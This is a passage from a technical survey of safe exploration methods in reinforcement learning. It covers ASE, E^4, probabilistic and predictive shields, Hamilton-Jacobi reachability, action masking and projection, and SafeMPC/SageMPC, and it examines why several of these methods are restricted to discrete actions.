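of $s''$. Every past observation gives such a region, and the true outcome lies where all the regions overlap. If the whole overlap is inside the safe set, the action is safe, and the algorithm adds $s$ to the set. It repeats this until the set stops growing.

In one of the paper's two simulations, a robot jumps up to 12 units left or right along a line. More than 3 units from the centre, mud shortens its jumps, and beyond 9 units it can't move at all. The constants are $L_s = 3$ and $L_a = 1$, and the seed runs from −3 to 3. Suppose the robot has already jumped 3 units left from 3 and landed at 0. From a state $s$ further right, the same jump lands within $3(s - 3)$ of 0, so it is certain to end inside the seed if $s$ is at most 4. This single observation therefore certifies every state between 3 and 4. With an unnecessarily large $L_s$ of 6, it would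 certify states only up to 3.5.

For each experiment, the algorithm divides the expected number of possible outcomes ruled out, across all states and actions, by the number of moves needed to carry it out. It chooses the experiment with the highest result. A simpler rule, which maximises the immediate growth of the safe set, did well at first and then stalled. In the second simulation, with a robot on hilly ground, the safe range ran from −6.6 to 6.6. Using the simpler rule, the robot certified states down to −6.2, stayed near that edge, and never got beyond 1.7 on the other side. The full algorithm did better. No method found the whole safe range within 600 actions, even though the problem had only 139 initial sample states and seven available actions. Random exploration soon reached unsafe states in the mud but stayed safe in the hills, where the robot could only make short jumps.

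If the Lipschitz constants are valid, the agent never enters a state from which it can't return. This guarantee is for finite sets of states and actions, but both simulated systems are continuous. The algorithm replaces their states with samples, and its safety test lacks the margin that Berkenkamp and colleagues use for states between samples. The method also scales badly with the number of state variables, because it has to explore the whole boundary of the safe set.

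### Analogous Safe-state Exploration

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) addresses transitions that are both unknown and random. Its algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), tries actions where they are safe in order to learn what similar actions would do elsewhere, much as a person might practise on a low tightrope before walking a high one.

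The agent knows the rewards in advance, and a negative reward marks a dangerous action. It still has to learn which actions lead to danger later. For example, a tightrope walker who loses balance may receive a reward of zero at that moment and a negative reward only after the fall.

The agent also needs a safe seed in which it can move freely, and an analogy between state-action pairs. The analogy matches each possible outcome of one pair with an outcome of the other, and $\Delta$ bounds the total difference in probability between matched outcomes. On a grid, for example, moving north from one square might be analogous to moving north from another, with every landing square shifted by the same amount.

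Finally, the agent needs a lower bound $\tau$ on the probability of every possible outcome. Without it, no finite number of trials could rule out a rare disaster. The agent estimates the outcome probabilities of an untried pair from a well-tested similar one. Its error bound for the new pair is the tested pair's error bound plus $\Delta$. Once this total is below $\tau/2$, the agent knows exactly which next states are possible. For example, if $\tau$ is 0.1 and the total is below 0.05, an outcome with an estimated probability of zero has a true probability below 0.05, so it can't happen.

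The agent then collects all pairs that have a sufficiently small error and no negative reward, and removes those that fail any of three tests:

1. The agent must have some chance of reaching the pair from the current safe set.
2. It must have some chance of getting back from there.
3. Every possible next state must offer at least one action that is still on the list or already in the safe set.

Removing one pair can make another fail, so the agent repeats the tests until the list stops changing. SafeMDP has similar tests for reaching a state and returning from it, but it does not need the third test because each move has only one outcome.

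"Some chance" of getting back is enough for the agent to return eventually with probability 1, because the third test ensures that it can't leave the certified states and so can keep trying. For example, if it has at least a 10 per cent chance of getting back within ten moves from any certified state, the chance that it is still away after 1,000 moves is at most $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003 per cent.

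Roderick and colleagues also explain why a way back matters even when the new region is safe. The agent might enter a small safe region that has a safe exit, but be unable to prove the exit is safe using only what it can try there. It would then stay forever and miss higher rewards elsewhere.

ASE computes an optimistic plan for collecting reward and tries to certify only the steps where this plan would leave the safe set. To do so, it looks inside the set for actions analogous to the moves needed to come back. If no such actions remain and it still can't certify a step, it drops that step and makes a new plan.

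With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. Even a small fixed risk at every step would break this guarantee. The theorem also limits the number of steps in which the agent's policy is worth at least $\epsilon$ less than the best policy that can always return to the seed. To prove this, Roderick and colleagues have to assume that for every pair on a way back, the current safe set already contains a similar one, with $\Delta$ at most $\tau/4$. This assumption is demanding because, for example, a rover whose safe set contains only sand can't prepare for ice.

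Learning the possible outcomes can also take a lot of data. For 150 states, a smallest outcome probability of 0.3, and a failure probability of one in 10,000 for each estimate, their formula requires about 10,000 trials of one action in one state. Most of these trials are needed because the formula treats every state as a possible outcome, so the requirement grows with the number of states.

The first test world was a grid with a 7-by-7 island in the middle and a 5-by-5 island on each side, separated by strips of dangerous squares. The agent could jump over a strip, but every move had a 60 per cent chance of landing to the left or right of its target. The second was a platform game with sand, ice and concrete, where the agent could reliably clear the gaps only from concrete. The table gives the average number of unsafe states that each algorithm entered.

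| Algorithm | Grid world | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| ASE | 0 | 0 |
| MBIE, which follows an optimistic plan | 85 | 83 |
| R-Max, which explores everything | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy, which sometimes acts at random | 915 | 768 |

The analogies alone don't explain the difference, because the unsafe algorithms had the same ones. Versions of R-Max and ε-greedy restricted to ASE's safe set also entered no unsafe states, but took many more poor actions before they converged. In the platform game, ASE explored only the part of the first island it needed for the jump, while the restricted R-Max explored all of it.

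These results show that the method works when the analogies are right. Roderick and colleagues wrote the analogies by hand, and in the game an action on ice counted as similar only to the same action on ice. They did not test wrong analogies, which could be dangerous. An agent that treated ice like concrete would expect every jump to reach full height, but half of its jumps from ice would fall short.

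### Entering unknown states with a budget for the way out

ASE avoids an action until it has identified all the possible outcomes. *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)* (Bossens and Bishop, 2021) lets the agent enter states about which it has little information, as long as it can leave without exceeding its cost limit. This constraint is the looser kind, a limit $d$ on expected discounted cost that must hold from every point in the agent's lifetime onwards.

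A state counts as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough to estimate its effects accurately. In known states, the agent follows a near-optimal policy if it has one, and otherwise heads for an unknown state. In unknown states, it takes the action it has tried least. Before each step, it checks whether it could take any action and then follow an escape policy back to the known states without exceeding its cost limit. For this check it assumes that every step in unknown states has the maximum cost $c_{\max}$, and that the transitions are the worst ones in an uncertainty set, a collection of models that should include the true one. After escaping, it follows a low-cost policy in known states for a while, so that the costs of repeated visits to unknown states don't add up.

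In one of the paper's numerical examples, the maximum cost is 1 per step, the discount factor is 0.98 and the limit on total cost is 25. After allowing for costs in known states, about 17.5 remains for the expedition, enough for 21 steps at maximum cost. The agent needs up to three steps on average to get back, so it can explore for 18 steps.

Bossens and Bishop prove that the agent finds a near-optimal policy after a polynomial number of actions and, with high probability, satisfies the cost constraint throughout. Let $N$ be the number of states, $T$ the planning horizon in steps, $G$ the largest possible discounted reward or cost, and Var the largest variance of rewards and costs. Up to constant factors, a state becomes known after

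$$m = \left(\frac{N\,T\,G}{\epsilon}\right)^4 \mathrm{Var}\, \ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

visits, and the agent needs at most about $(T\,G\,N\,m/\epsilon)\ln(N/\delta)$ actions in total. Doubling the number of states therefore multiplies the bound by at least 32. For 100 states, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards and costs of at most 1, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $m$ is about $2 \times 10^{17}$, so this bound, like SafeMDP's, is far too large to use.

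The method needs a budget that covers several steps at maximum cost, roughly one more than the agent may need to get back. Such a budget makes sense for fuel or wear, but not if a single maximum-cost step means a crash. The uncertainty set must also be small enough to guarantee an escape, which is impossible if it includes a model in which no action leads back. The agent's own data can't narrow the set in a state it has never visited, so prior knowledge has to narrow it.

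### Shields that allow for random outcomes

Researchers were still working on finite domains in 2025, including with shields, which check each action and block or replace it if it is too dangerous. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) describes a method that limits the probability that a run ever reaches an unsafe state to a chosen number $p$. The agent must know the transition probabilities that matter for safety, but it can learn about reward by trial and error. ASE instead assumes known rewards and unknown transitions.

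They first compute the smallest achievable probability $b(s)$ of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s$. It is 1 for unsafe states, and for all others

$$b(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} f(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s')$$

where $f(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$. This has the form of a Bellman equation with danger in place of reward. Ordinary value iteration starts with zero for all safe states and approaches the answer from below, so stopping early would make the world look safer than it is. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use variants that give an upper bound.

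The shield then gives the agent a risk allowance, which starts at $p$. With each action, the agent assigns a new allowance to each possible next state. The average of the new allowances, weighted by probability, can't exceed the old one, and no state may receive less than its upper bound on $b$. Suppose the allowance is 0.05 and an action leads to one state with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. If their bounds are 0.01 and 0.3, the action needs at least $0.009 + 0.03 = 0.039$, so the shield permits it. If the second bound were 0.5, the action would need at least 0.059, so the agent could use it only as part of a random mixture with a safer action.

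Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that chooses actions based on the current state and allowance keeps the risk at or below $p$, both during and after training. An ordinary learning algorithm can therefore train inside the shield, which they report is practical in experiments. However, the limit applies to each run, so with $p = 0.01$, 1,000 training runs could include ten visits to unsafe states without breaking the guarantee.

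A hard safety guarantee must account for every possible next state, however unlikely. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, assume a model that lists all these states and a fallback controller that always has a safe action. Their agent never violates the safety constraints if it starts where this controller works. It learns with Dyna-Q, a standard algorithm that updates a table of action values from real and simulated experience.

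A simple shield replaces an unsafe action with a fixed one, such as stopping, which can leave the agent stuck. The predictive shield checks whether the agent's policy would stay safe for the next few steps. If not, it copies the action values for nearby states and updates the copy using simulated moves with the shield active. The agent uses the updated values to choose an action, and the shield then checks that action.

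Jin and colleagues trained the agent on two small grids, then added obstacles to one and temporarily closed a gate in the other. The table gives the number of steps to the goal relative to the shortest route.

| Method | New obstacles | Closed gate |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | Collision | Collision |
| Stop before unsafe actions | Stuck | 1.000 |
| Predictive shield, one step ahead | 1.062 | 1.058 |
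| Predictive shield, two steps ahead | 1.046 | 1.050 |
| Dyna-Q retrained on the changed grid | 1.000 | 1.354 |

Looking two steps ahead instead of one shortened the route only slightly, but raised the computing time per step from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds on the grid with new obstacles. Stopping worked perfectly at the gate because the gate soon opened. The agent trained without a shield and learned about collisions through a penalty of 50 points. The experiment therefore tests safety after training, although the same kind of shield could also operate during training.

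### What still has to be finite

ASE and E^4 improve the most on methods that assume a known map, because they can learn where actions lead and plan for random outcomes, such as a wheel slipping. The 2025 shields also account for random outcomes, but the user must specify in advance which outcomes are possible.

Most of these methods need states, actions or outcomes that can be listed. ASE needs every possible outcome to have at least some minimum positive probability, but if a wheel can slip by any distance between 0 and 10 centimetres, each exact distance may have a probability of zero. E^4 counts how often the agent has tried each action. With a continuous steering angle, some angles would always be untried, so no state would ever become known. The probabilistic shield stores a risk bound for every state and compares the available actions. Jin and colleagues note that a fine grid over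 continuous states and actions can make methods like theirs infeasible.

The deterministic algorithm of 2019 depends least on a finite set of actions. Its constant $L_a$ limits what an untried action can do, and a state counts as safe if it has at least one suitable action. But the algorithm still decides what to try next by going through a finite list of actions in every certified state it knows how to reach.

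## Where the restriction to discrete actions comes from

The common claim about safe exploration is that the methods work only with discrete actions because they model the environment through value functions. Published descriptions support the restriction for some of the methods. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) groups SafeMDP, SafeExpOpt-MDP and SNO-MDP together as methods for discrete states and actions. It discusses the 2017 method of Berkenkamp and colleagues separately, and objects instead that this method needs a "generative simulator", which can return the outcome of any action in any state on request. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) describes the 2017 method as a "discretized deterministic control framework". That description fits the method's grid of states, but a reader could easily conclude that the actions are discrete too.

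Fan and Li (2019), in *Safety-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning via Online Gaussian Process Estimation*, claim more broadly that model-based methods typically can't handle continuous or large state and action spaces. They attribute this to the curse of dimensionality, in which the size of a grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. None of these three papers attributes the restriction to value functions, and Fan and Li even use value functions to handle continuous actions.

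The phrase "model the environment through value functions" also conflates models with value functions. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes agents that use a model to predict future states and rewards from agents that learn the value of actions through repeated trials. An agent can have a model without a value function, or the reverse. SafeMDP has a model (the known transition function) and no value function, yet its actions are discrete, so value functions can't be the whole explanation for the restriction.

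### The cost of maximising over actions

For an agent that plans for reward, the argument about value functions is still a serious one. The best achievable value satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_a \left[ r(s) + \gamma V(f(s, a)) \right]$$

so the agent has to find the best action every time it updates a state. The rover in SNO-MDP has five moves, which means five evaluations. A robot arm with seven joints and 11 torque levels per joint has $11^7$ combinations, about 19.5 million, for every state. At a million evaluations per second, one update of one state would take about 20 seconds, and value iteration updates every state many times.

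A coarser grid takes less computation, since three levels per joint give only 2,187 combinations, but it may leave out good actions. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, mention a comparison in autonomous driving where an agent with three discrete actions reached its goal less often than one with continuous actions, and they suspect that the coarse grid was the cause. A finer grid soon becomes impractical. If torques range from −1 to 1, the best torque for each joint can be up to 0.1 away from the nearest of 11 levels. Reducing this to 0.01 takes 101 levels per joint and about $10^{14}$ combinations.

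Overlooking the best action can also undermine a proof about reward, such as Wachi and Sui's, because the agent may then compute a value below that of the best policy. A Lipschitz condition could bound the loss, but the bound would be small only on a fine grid.

Overlooking an action is less dangerous than overlooking a state. A state is safe if at least one action there lets the agent stay safe from then on. An agent that knows the transitions but tests only a coarse grid of actions may therefore reject a safe state, but it won't accept an unsafe one. A coarse grid of states can miss an unsafe state between two safe grid points, which is why the check used by Berkenkamp and colleagues needs a margin.

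Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, study a value function for safety over continuous states but finite actions. Their $b(s, a)$ is 0 if the agent can avoid failure forever after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and 1 if it can't. With $i(s) = 1$ for failure states and 0 for all others, and $s' = f(s, a)$, the best achievable values satisfy

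$$b(s, a) = i(s) + (1 - i(s)) \min_{a'} b(s', a')$$

A finite set of actions makes the minimum easy to compute. It also limits the number of states the agent could reach in $t$ steps, to at most $5^t$ with five actions, even though the state space is continuous. The neural network that learns $b$ has one output per action, so it would need 19.5 million outputs for the robot arm. The argument about value functions applies much better to this method than to SafeMDP.

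The equation also has a useless solution in which every pair counts as unsafe. Castellano and colleagues avoid it by training on some data known to be safe, which serves a purpose similar to a safe seed. But their agent learns from episodes that can end in failure, so the method doesn't guarantee safety during training.

### What is discrete in SafeMDP and SNO-MDP

In the grid methods, the actions are discrete mainly because the states are. Suppose a rover on a map of 8,400 squares could steer in any direction. If each command leads to exactly one square, the commands have at most 8,400 different outcomes, and in practice the rover can reach only a few neighbouring squares in one step. In SNO-MDP, reward and safety depend only on the state, so the agent can treat all commands that lead to the same square as one action. Wachi and Sui's Bellman equation takes its maximum over next states and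 contains no action variable. Continuous actions would make no difference to this algorithm unless the states were continuous as well.

With continuous states, most of the algorithm would stop working. The agent could no longer certify states by going through a list. Each round of the return test would add a region instead of a few states. The computer would have to store that region, which could have a complicated shape, and the process might never end.

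The agent would also need a new way to move between states, because Dijkstra's algorithm plans routes between listed states and a continuous system rarely lands exactly on one. The method of Berkenkamp and colleagues avoids this problem because it does not need to plan a route back.

None of these steps uses a value function. Even if a learned policy replaced the maximum in SNO-MDP, the agent would still need the list of states, the repeated return test and the graph search.

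### Why the sample bounds count cells

A finer grid can approximate continuous states, but it weakens the guarantees. In the exploration theorems for SafeMDP, SNO-MDP and the 2017 method, the required number of measurements or actions grows with the number of cells the agent could certify. The table shows the minimum growth in this bound when the grid spacing is halved in every direction.

| Method | What the bound depends on | Growth when the spacing halves |
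|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP on a flat map | Safe states | 4 times |
| SNO-MDP on a flat map | Safe states times the diameter | 8 times |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues, pendulum | Safe pairs of a state and an action | 8 times |

Halving the grid spacing on a flat map quadruples the number of squares and doubles the number of moves in the longest route. The pendulum has two state variables and one torque, so halving the spacing multiplies the number of state-action pairs by $2^3 = 8$. The true growth is larger in both cases because the confidence multiplier and the information capacity also increase with the number of measurements.

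Of these three bounds, only the one by Berkenkamp and colleagues depends on the number of actions, and even there the number of states usually has a larger effect. A seven-joint arm has 14 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and seven torques as actions. Halving the grid spacing in every dimension multiplies the number of states by 16,384 and the number of actions by 128, so the number of state-action pairs grows by a factor of about 2.1 million.

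The bound depends on the number of cells because the proofs cover the worst case, in which each batch of measurements lets the agent certify only one more cell. A finer grid has more cells, so the worst case takes more batches, even though the terrain is no harder to learn. One measurement improves the Gaussian process's estimates for all the nearby cells, and the agent may be able to certify many of them at once. The growth therefore comes from the method of proof, and later proofs for agents that plan whole trajectories don't use the cell count. For SafeMDP and SNO-MDP, the bound goes to infinity as the grid spacing approaches zero, so their theorems guarantee nothing about exploration in a continuous space.

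### Replacing the maximum with a gradient

An agent doesn't have to compare all actions to improve on the one it has. Berkenkamp and colleagues use the slope of the value function to adjust a continuous policy. For example, suppose an action $a$ moves the system from $s$ to $s + a$ and costs $a^2$, the long-run cost from a state is $J(s) = s^2$, and the discount factor is 0.9. From $s = 1$, the agent wants to minimise

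$$a^2 + 0.9\,(1 + a)^2$$

The slope of this cost is $2a + 1.8(1 + a)$. At $a = 0$ it is 1.8, so a negative action is better. Following the slope downhill leads to $a \approx -0.47$ without a list of candidate actions.

With a neural network policy, the chain rule extends the calculation to the network's parameters. It multiplies the derivative of long-run cost with respect to the next state, the derivative of the next state with respect to the action, and the derivative of the action with respect to each parameter. For the seven-joint arm, the slope with respect to the action has seven components, and computing it takes far less work than 19.5 million evaluations.

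Actor-critic methods use the same idea without a model of the dynamics. Fan and Li build on one of them, DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient). One network, the critic, estimates $Q(s, a)$, the long-run reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Another network, the actor, outputs the action. Training moves the actor's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_a Q(s, a)\big|_{a = \pi(s)}\ \nabla_\theta \pi(s)$$

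averaged over the states in the training data. The actor thus takes the place of the maximum.

The agent is no longer guaranteed to find the exact maximum. If the critic's estimate has a peak of 5 at a torque of −0.5 and a peak of 8 at 0.6, an actor that starts near −0.5 will probably settle on the lower peak. The critic's estimate also contains errors of its own. A proof that depends on the true maximum, such as the one for SNO-MDP's reward, therefore doesn't apply. The safety guarantee of Berkenkamp and colleagues doesn't depend on finding the maximum, because they check the policy separately after each update.

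Fan and Li add another critic for the accumulated safety cost and use it as a candidate Lyapunov function. A Gaussian process estimates how this function changes from one step to the next. They report far fewer falls during training on a locomotion task with many continuous states and actions. This is good evidence that value functions can guide safer exploration with continuous actions, but weaker evidence that they can guarantee safety. The Gaussian process learns from the critic's estimates, so its confidence intervals are valid only if the critic's errors stay within a fixed noise bound. That is hard to ensure for a neural network early in training.

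### An exact maximum in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method from control theory for computing which states are safe. For some systems, it lets the agent find the exact maximum over continuous actions with a short formula. Krasowski and colleagues trace the method's use in safe learning to 2014 work by Akametalu and colleagues, which Fisac and colleagues later extended to a general framework.

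The method computes a safety value $W(s)$, the smallest distance to failure that the system will reach from state $s$ if the agent always acts as safely as possible and disturbances are as bad as possible. Distances are negative inside the failure region, so a state with a positive $W$ is safe. $W$ is like an ordinary value function, except that it takes the minimum over time instead of the sum. It solves a partial differential equation, and a computer usually approximates the solution on a grid of states.

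The calculation needs the action that raises $W$ fastest, or lowers it most slowly, in each state. In many mechanical systems, the dynamics are linear in the action:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = m(s) + B(s)\,a$$

Here $m(s)$ is the motion without any action, and column $B_j(s)$ of the matrix $B(s)$ is the effect of motor $j$. Leaving disturbances aside for a moment, the chain rule gives the rate at which $W$ changes:

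$$\frac{dW}{dt} = \nabla W(s) \cdot m(s) + \sum_j c_j a_j \quad \text{with} \quad c_j = \nabla W(s) \cdot B_j(s)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the action. If each $a_j$ can take any value between −1 and 1, each product $c_j a_j$ is at most $|c_j|$. It reaches this value at $a_j = 1$ if $c_j$ is positive and at $a_j = -1$ if $c_j$ is negative. If $c_j$ is zero, the choice makes no difference. The maximum is therefore

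$$\nabla W(s) \cdot m(s) + \sum_j |c_j|$$

With two motors and coefficients of 0.4 and −0.3, the best action is $(1, -1)$, which adds 0.7 to the rate. For the seven-joint arm, finding the best action requires seven coefficients and their signs. For a pendulum, torque acts only on the angular velocity, so the safest action is full torque in whichever direction increases $W$.

A disturbance with its own limits adds another linear term, and the same reasoning gives its worst case. The formula requires separate limits for each motor and continuous time. If a digital controller holds each action for a full time step, the result is only approximate, and if the dynamics aren't linear in the action, the agent may have to search for the maximum again.

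The agent doesn't always have to use the safest action. As Krasowski and colleagues describe the method, a learned policy acts freely inside the safe set, and the safety controller takes over at the border. The learned policy can therefore have continuous actions too.

The remaining obstacle, as in the 2017 method, is the grid of states. Krasowski and colleagues report that Hamilton-Jacobi reachability becomes infeasible for systems with more than four state variables. They also describe set-based reachability, which represents sets of states as simple shapes. For most of these shapes, computing time grows only polynomially with the number of state variables, but the method can't represent arbitrary non-convex sets.

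### Masking, replacement and projection

Another way to avoid searching over all actions is to let the agent propose one and then check that it is safe. Krasowski and colleagues compare three ways to keep an agent's actions safe. All three need a model for the safety check, although the learning algorithm may not need one.

Action masking lets the agent choose only from actions that have already passed the check. This is simple with discrete actions. If a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is unsafe, the other two are rescaled to 0.6 and 0.4. But the number of checks grows in proportion to the number of actions, so the robot arm again needs 19.5 million checks per state.

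For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues found no existing masking method and proposed one that shrinks the action range to fit inside the safe range. If torques run from −1 to 1 and the safe ones from −0.4 to 0.4, a proposed torque of 0.5 becomes 0.2. The shrunken range must have the same centre as the original, which can exclude many safe actions. If the safe torques ran from −0.2 to 1, the agent could use only those between −0.2 and 0.2, a third of the safe range.

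Action replacement checks only the proposed action and, if that action is unsafe, substitutes a safe one. The substitute can be a random safe action or the output of a fallback controller. With a fallback controller, the computation doesn't depend on the number of actions, so replacement works equally well for a rover with five moves and an arm with continuous torques.

Action projection replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. If two torques must add up to at least 0.5 and the agent proposes zero for both, the closest safe choice is 0.25 for each. When the dynamics are linear in the action, safety conditions often become linear inequalities like this one, which makes the closest safe action efficient to compute. Projection suits continuous actions, but discrete actions may have no meaningful distance between them.

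Krasowski and colleagues list 21 such approaches that aren't tied to one application, including their own, and most of them handle continuous actions.

| Approach | Continuous actions | Discrete actions |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 6 | 3 |
| Projection | 8 | 0 |
| Masking | 1 | 3 |

Two of the masking methods combine continuous states with discrete actions, so the two kinds of discreteness don't have to go together.

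They also tested all three approaches on a pendulum and on a simulated quadrotor with six state variables and two actions, using five learning algorithm set-ups, some with discrete and some with continuous actions. None of the three approaches violated the safety constraint, but the unprotected algorithms still did after training had converged. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the highest reward on average. Projection sometimes failed to find a solution because of small numerical errors, and it tended to put actions at the edge of the safe set, which left few safe actions for the next step. Continuous masking did well on the pendulum but had mixed results on the quadrotor.

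The averages combine discrete and continuous algorithms, so they don't show how much the type of action matters. The absence of violations is also expected, because the safety check had a model that covered all the disturbances in the simulation. An agent that still has to learn its dynamics starts without such a model.

### Which part of the claim holds

SafeMDP, SafeExpOpt-MDP and SNO-MDP are restricted to discrete actions mainly because they rely on a finite list of states. This list is hard to replace because the certificates, the return test and the exploration bounds all depend on it. Value functions are at most a secondary reason, since SafeMDP has no value function but is still restricted to discrete actions. SafeExpOpt-MDP and SNO-MDP take a maximum over actions, which would require a lot of computation with many motors, but this is the easiest part to replace.

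| Method | Value function | States | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP | None | Finite | Finite |
| SNO-MDP | Reward | Finite | Finite |
| Castellano and colleagues | Safety | Continuous | Finite |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | Cost | Continuous, with a grid for the check | Continuous |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Safety | Continuous, with a grid for the calculation | Continuous |

The claim that Berkenkamp and colleagues' method is restricted to discrete actions is right only about their exploration analysis and choice of experiments, which use a finite set of actions. Their policy outputs continuous torques and improves with the help of a value function. Their safety check would suit a robot with many motors and few state variables quite well, but most robots have at least two state variables per motor.

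## 2018 to 2025: continuous actions through trajectory optimisation

The 2017 method needs a grid of states because it certifies a whole region at once. An agent has much less to check if it only verifies that its next few actions are safe. It can plan a single sequence of actions that ends in a region where a known policy keeps it safe, carry out the first part and plan again. Control engineers call this model predictive control (MPC).

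For a car with four state variables and two action variables, a 25-step plan consists of 150 numbers, while a grid with 100 values per state variable would have 100 million states. An optimiser adjusts the numbers in the plan by following gradients, so the actions can be continuous and it doesn't need a value for every state. However, the agent learns only whether this one plan is safe, so it has to solve a new optimisation problem every time it replans.

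### SafeMPC: every plan ends somewhere safe

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) uses the same kind of model as the 2017 method: a prior model $f_0$ plus an error $e$ that a Gaussian process learns. The agent starts with known limits on states and actions, such as the edges of a lane and the largest steering angle. It also starts with a terminal set, a region in which a backup controller can keep the system indefinitely. For a car, this could be the middle of the lane at low speed.

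At each time step, their algorithm, SafeMPC, does the following.

1. Consider a sequence of $T$ actions, each with a rule for correcting deviations from the planned state.
2. Compute an ellipsoid that contains every state the first action may lead to, then another for the second action, and so on.
3. Accept the plan only if all the ellipsoids and actions stay within their limits and the last ellipsoid lies inside the terminal set.
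4. Among the acceptable plans, look for the one that best serves the current objective, such as visiting states where the model is uncertain.
5. Carry out the first action and start again.

When the optimiser finds no acceptable plan, the agent continues with the last plan it accepted and switches to the backup controller when that plan runs out. With $T = 4$, for example, the agent might take the first action of a plan and then fail to find a new one three times in a row. After each failure it takes the next action of the old plan, so after the fourth action it is in the terminal set.

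The safety proof follows from this fallback. If the confidence intervals hold, the agent always has either a new plan that leads to the terminal set or the remainder of an old one. It therefore stays within the limits at all times with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The theorem doesn't guarantee how much the agent will learn, since an agent that never left the terminal set would also satisfy it.

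### How the bounds widen with the horizon

To compute the next ellipsoid, SafeMPC treats the prior model as linear around the centre $p$ of the present one and then adds a margin for everything this leaves out. For each state variable, the margin is

$$\beta\sigma(p, a) + \tfrac{1}{2} L_\nabla\, \rho^2 + L_e\, \rho$$

where $\rho$ is the largest distance from the centre to the edge of the present ellipsoid. The first term is the model's uncertainty at the centre. The second bounds the error from treating $f_0$ as linear, with $L_\nabla$ limiting how fast its slope can change. The third allows for the error $e$ being different away from the centre, with $L_e$ as its Lipschitz constant.

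Since the margin grows with $\rho$, uncertainty at one step creates more uncertainty at the next. Suppose there is one state variable, the prior model is linear and multiplies deviations by 1.1, $L_e$ is 0.2, and $\beta\sigma$ is 0.01 everywhere. Each step then multiplies the distance from the centre to the edge by 1.3 and adds 0.01, so the distance is 0.01 after one step, 0.023 after two, 0.09 after five, 0.43 after ten and about 1.3 after 14. The correction rules in step 1 help by pulling the system back towards the planned path. If they reduced the overall factor from 1.3 to 0.8, the distance would never exceed 0.05.

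Much of this widening is unnecessary. Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues (2024), in *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC*, point out that SafeMPC assumes the worst error at each step independently, although the true dynamics don't change during the plan. For example, if friction on a stretch of road is higher than predicted, it will still be higher when the car passes the same spot again, but SafeMPC's ellipsoids also allow for it being lower the second time.

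Koller and colleagues tested SafeMPC on a simulated pendulum with limited torque, starting from 25 measurements inside the terminal set. They first let the agent restart from any state it chose, as long as the plan from there led back to the terminal set, and compared horizons of one to five steps over 300 measurements. With a horizon of one, the agent could go only one step outside the terminal set, and it soon stopped learning much. A horizon of four gave the most information. With a horizon of five, the bounds on the last state were so wide at first that the agent was too cautious.

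In the other experiment, the pendulum ran for 200 steps without restarts, and a horizon of four was again best. Koller and colleagues also tried adding a longer plan, based on a rougher prediction with no safety guarantee. It had to share its first action with the certified plan, so the agent could always fall back on the certified plan. Adding the longer plan increased the information gained at every horizon except one.

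The experiments used $\beta = 2$, as in the 2017 experiment. They measured information gained rather than how often the pendulum fell under different settings, so the results are better evidence about the choice of horizon than about the failure rate.

### SageMPC: known dynamics and an unknown constraint

An agent that knows the dynamics exactly doesn't have this problem, since each plan leads to a single trajectory. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) assumes such an agent. As in SafeMDP, the agent knows how it moves but not where it is safe to go. Unlike SafeMDP, the paper's algorithm, SageMPC, works with continuous states, continuous actions and non-linear motion such as a car's.

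The system moves according to $ds/dt = f(s, a)$, and the agent learns the safety function $g$ from noisy measurements. Its pessimistic set $S^-$ contains the states where the lower confidence bound $l(s)$ is at least $h$. Its optimistic set $S^+$ contains those where the upper bound $u(s)$ is at least $h + \epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ again the accuracy that the user asks for. For a terminal set $X$ and a set $S$ of permitted states, the reachable and returnable states are

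$$R_T(X, S) = \{ s(t') : s(0) \in X,\ s(T) \in X,\ s(t) \in S \text{ for all } t \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } T \}$$

where $s(t)$ can be any trajectory the system is able to follow and $t'$ any time between 0 and $T$. A state belongs to the set if some trajectory of length $T$ leaves the terminal set, passes through the state, and comes back without ever leaving $S$.

Speed is part of a car's state, so a car may be able to return from a place at one speed but not at another. Suppose the certified ground ends six metres ahead, the car has no room to turn, and it can brake at 5 metres per second squared. At 5 metres per second it needs 2.5 metres to stop, but at 10 metres per second it needs 10 metres and would overshoot.

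SafeMDP computes its set of reachable and returnable states by going through a list. SageMPC never computes $R_T$ at all. It asks an optimiser for one trajectory that meets the definition and passes through a state where

$$u(s) - l(s) \geq \epsilon$$

In the basic version, the agent drives to that state, measures $g$, updates the Gaussian process and follows the rest of the trajectory back to the terminal set. Exploration ends when no such trajectory exists.

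### A sample bound without grid cells

The number of measurements is limited because each one has to provide some information. At the chosen state, the confidence interval is at least $\epsilon$ wide and at most $2\beta\sigma$ wide, so

$$\epsilon^2 \leq 4\beta^2\sigma^2$$

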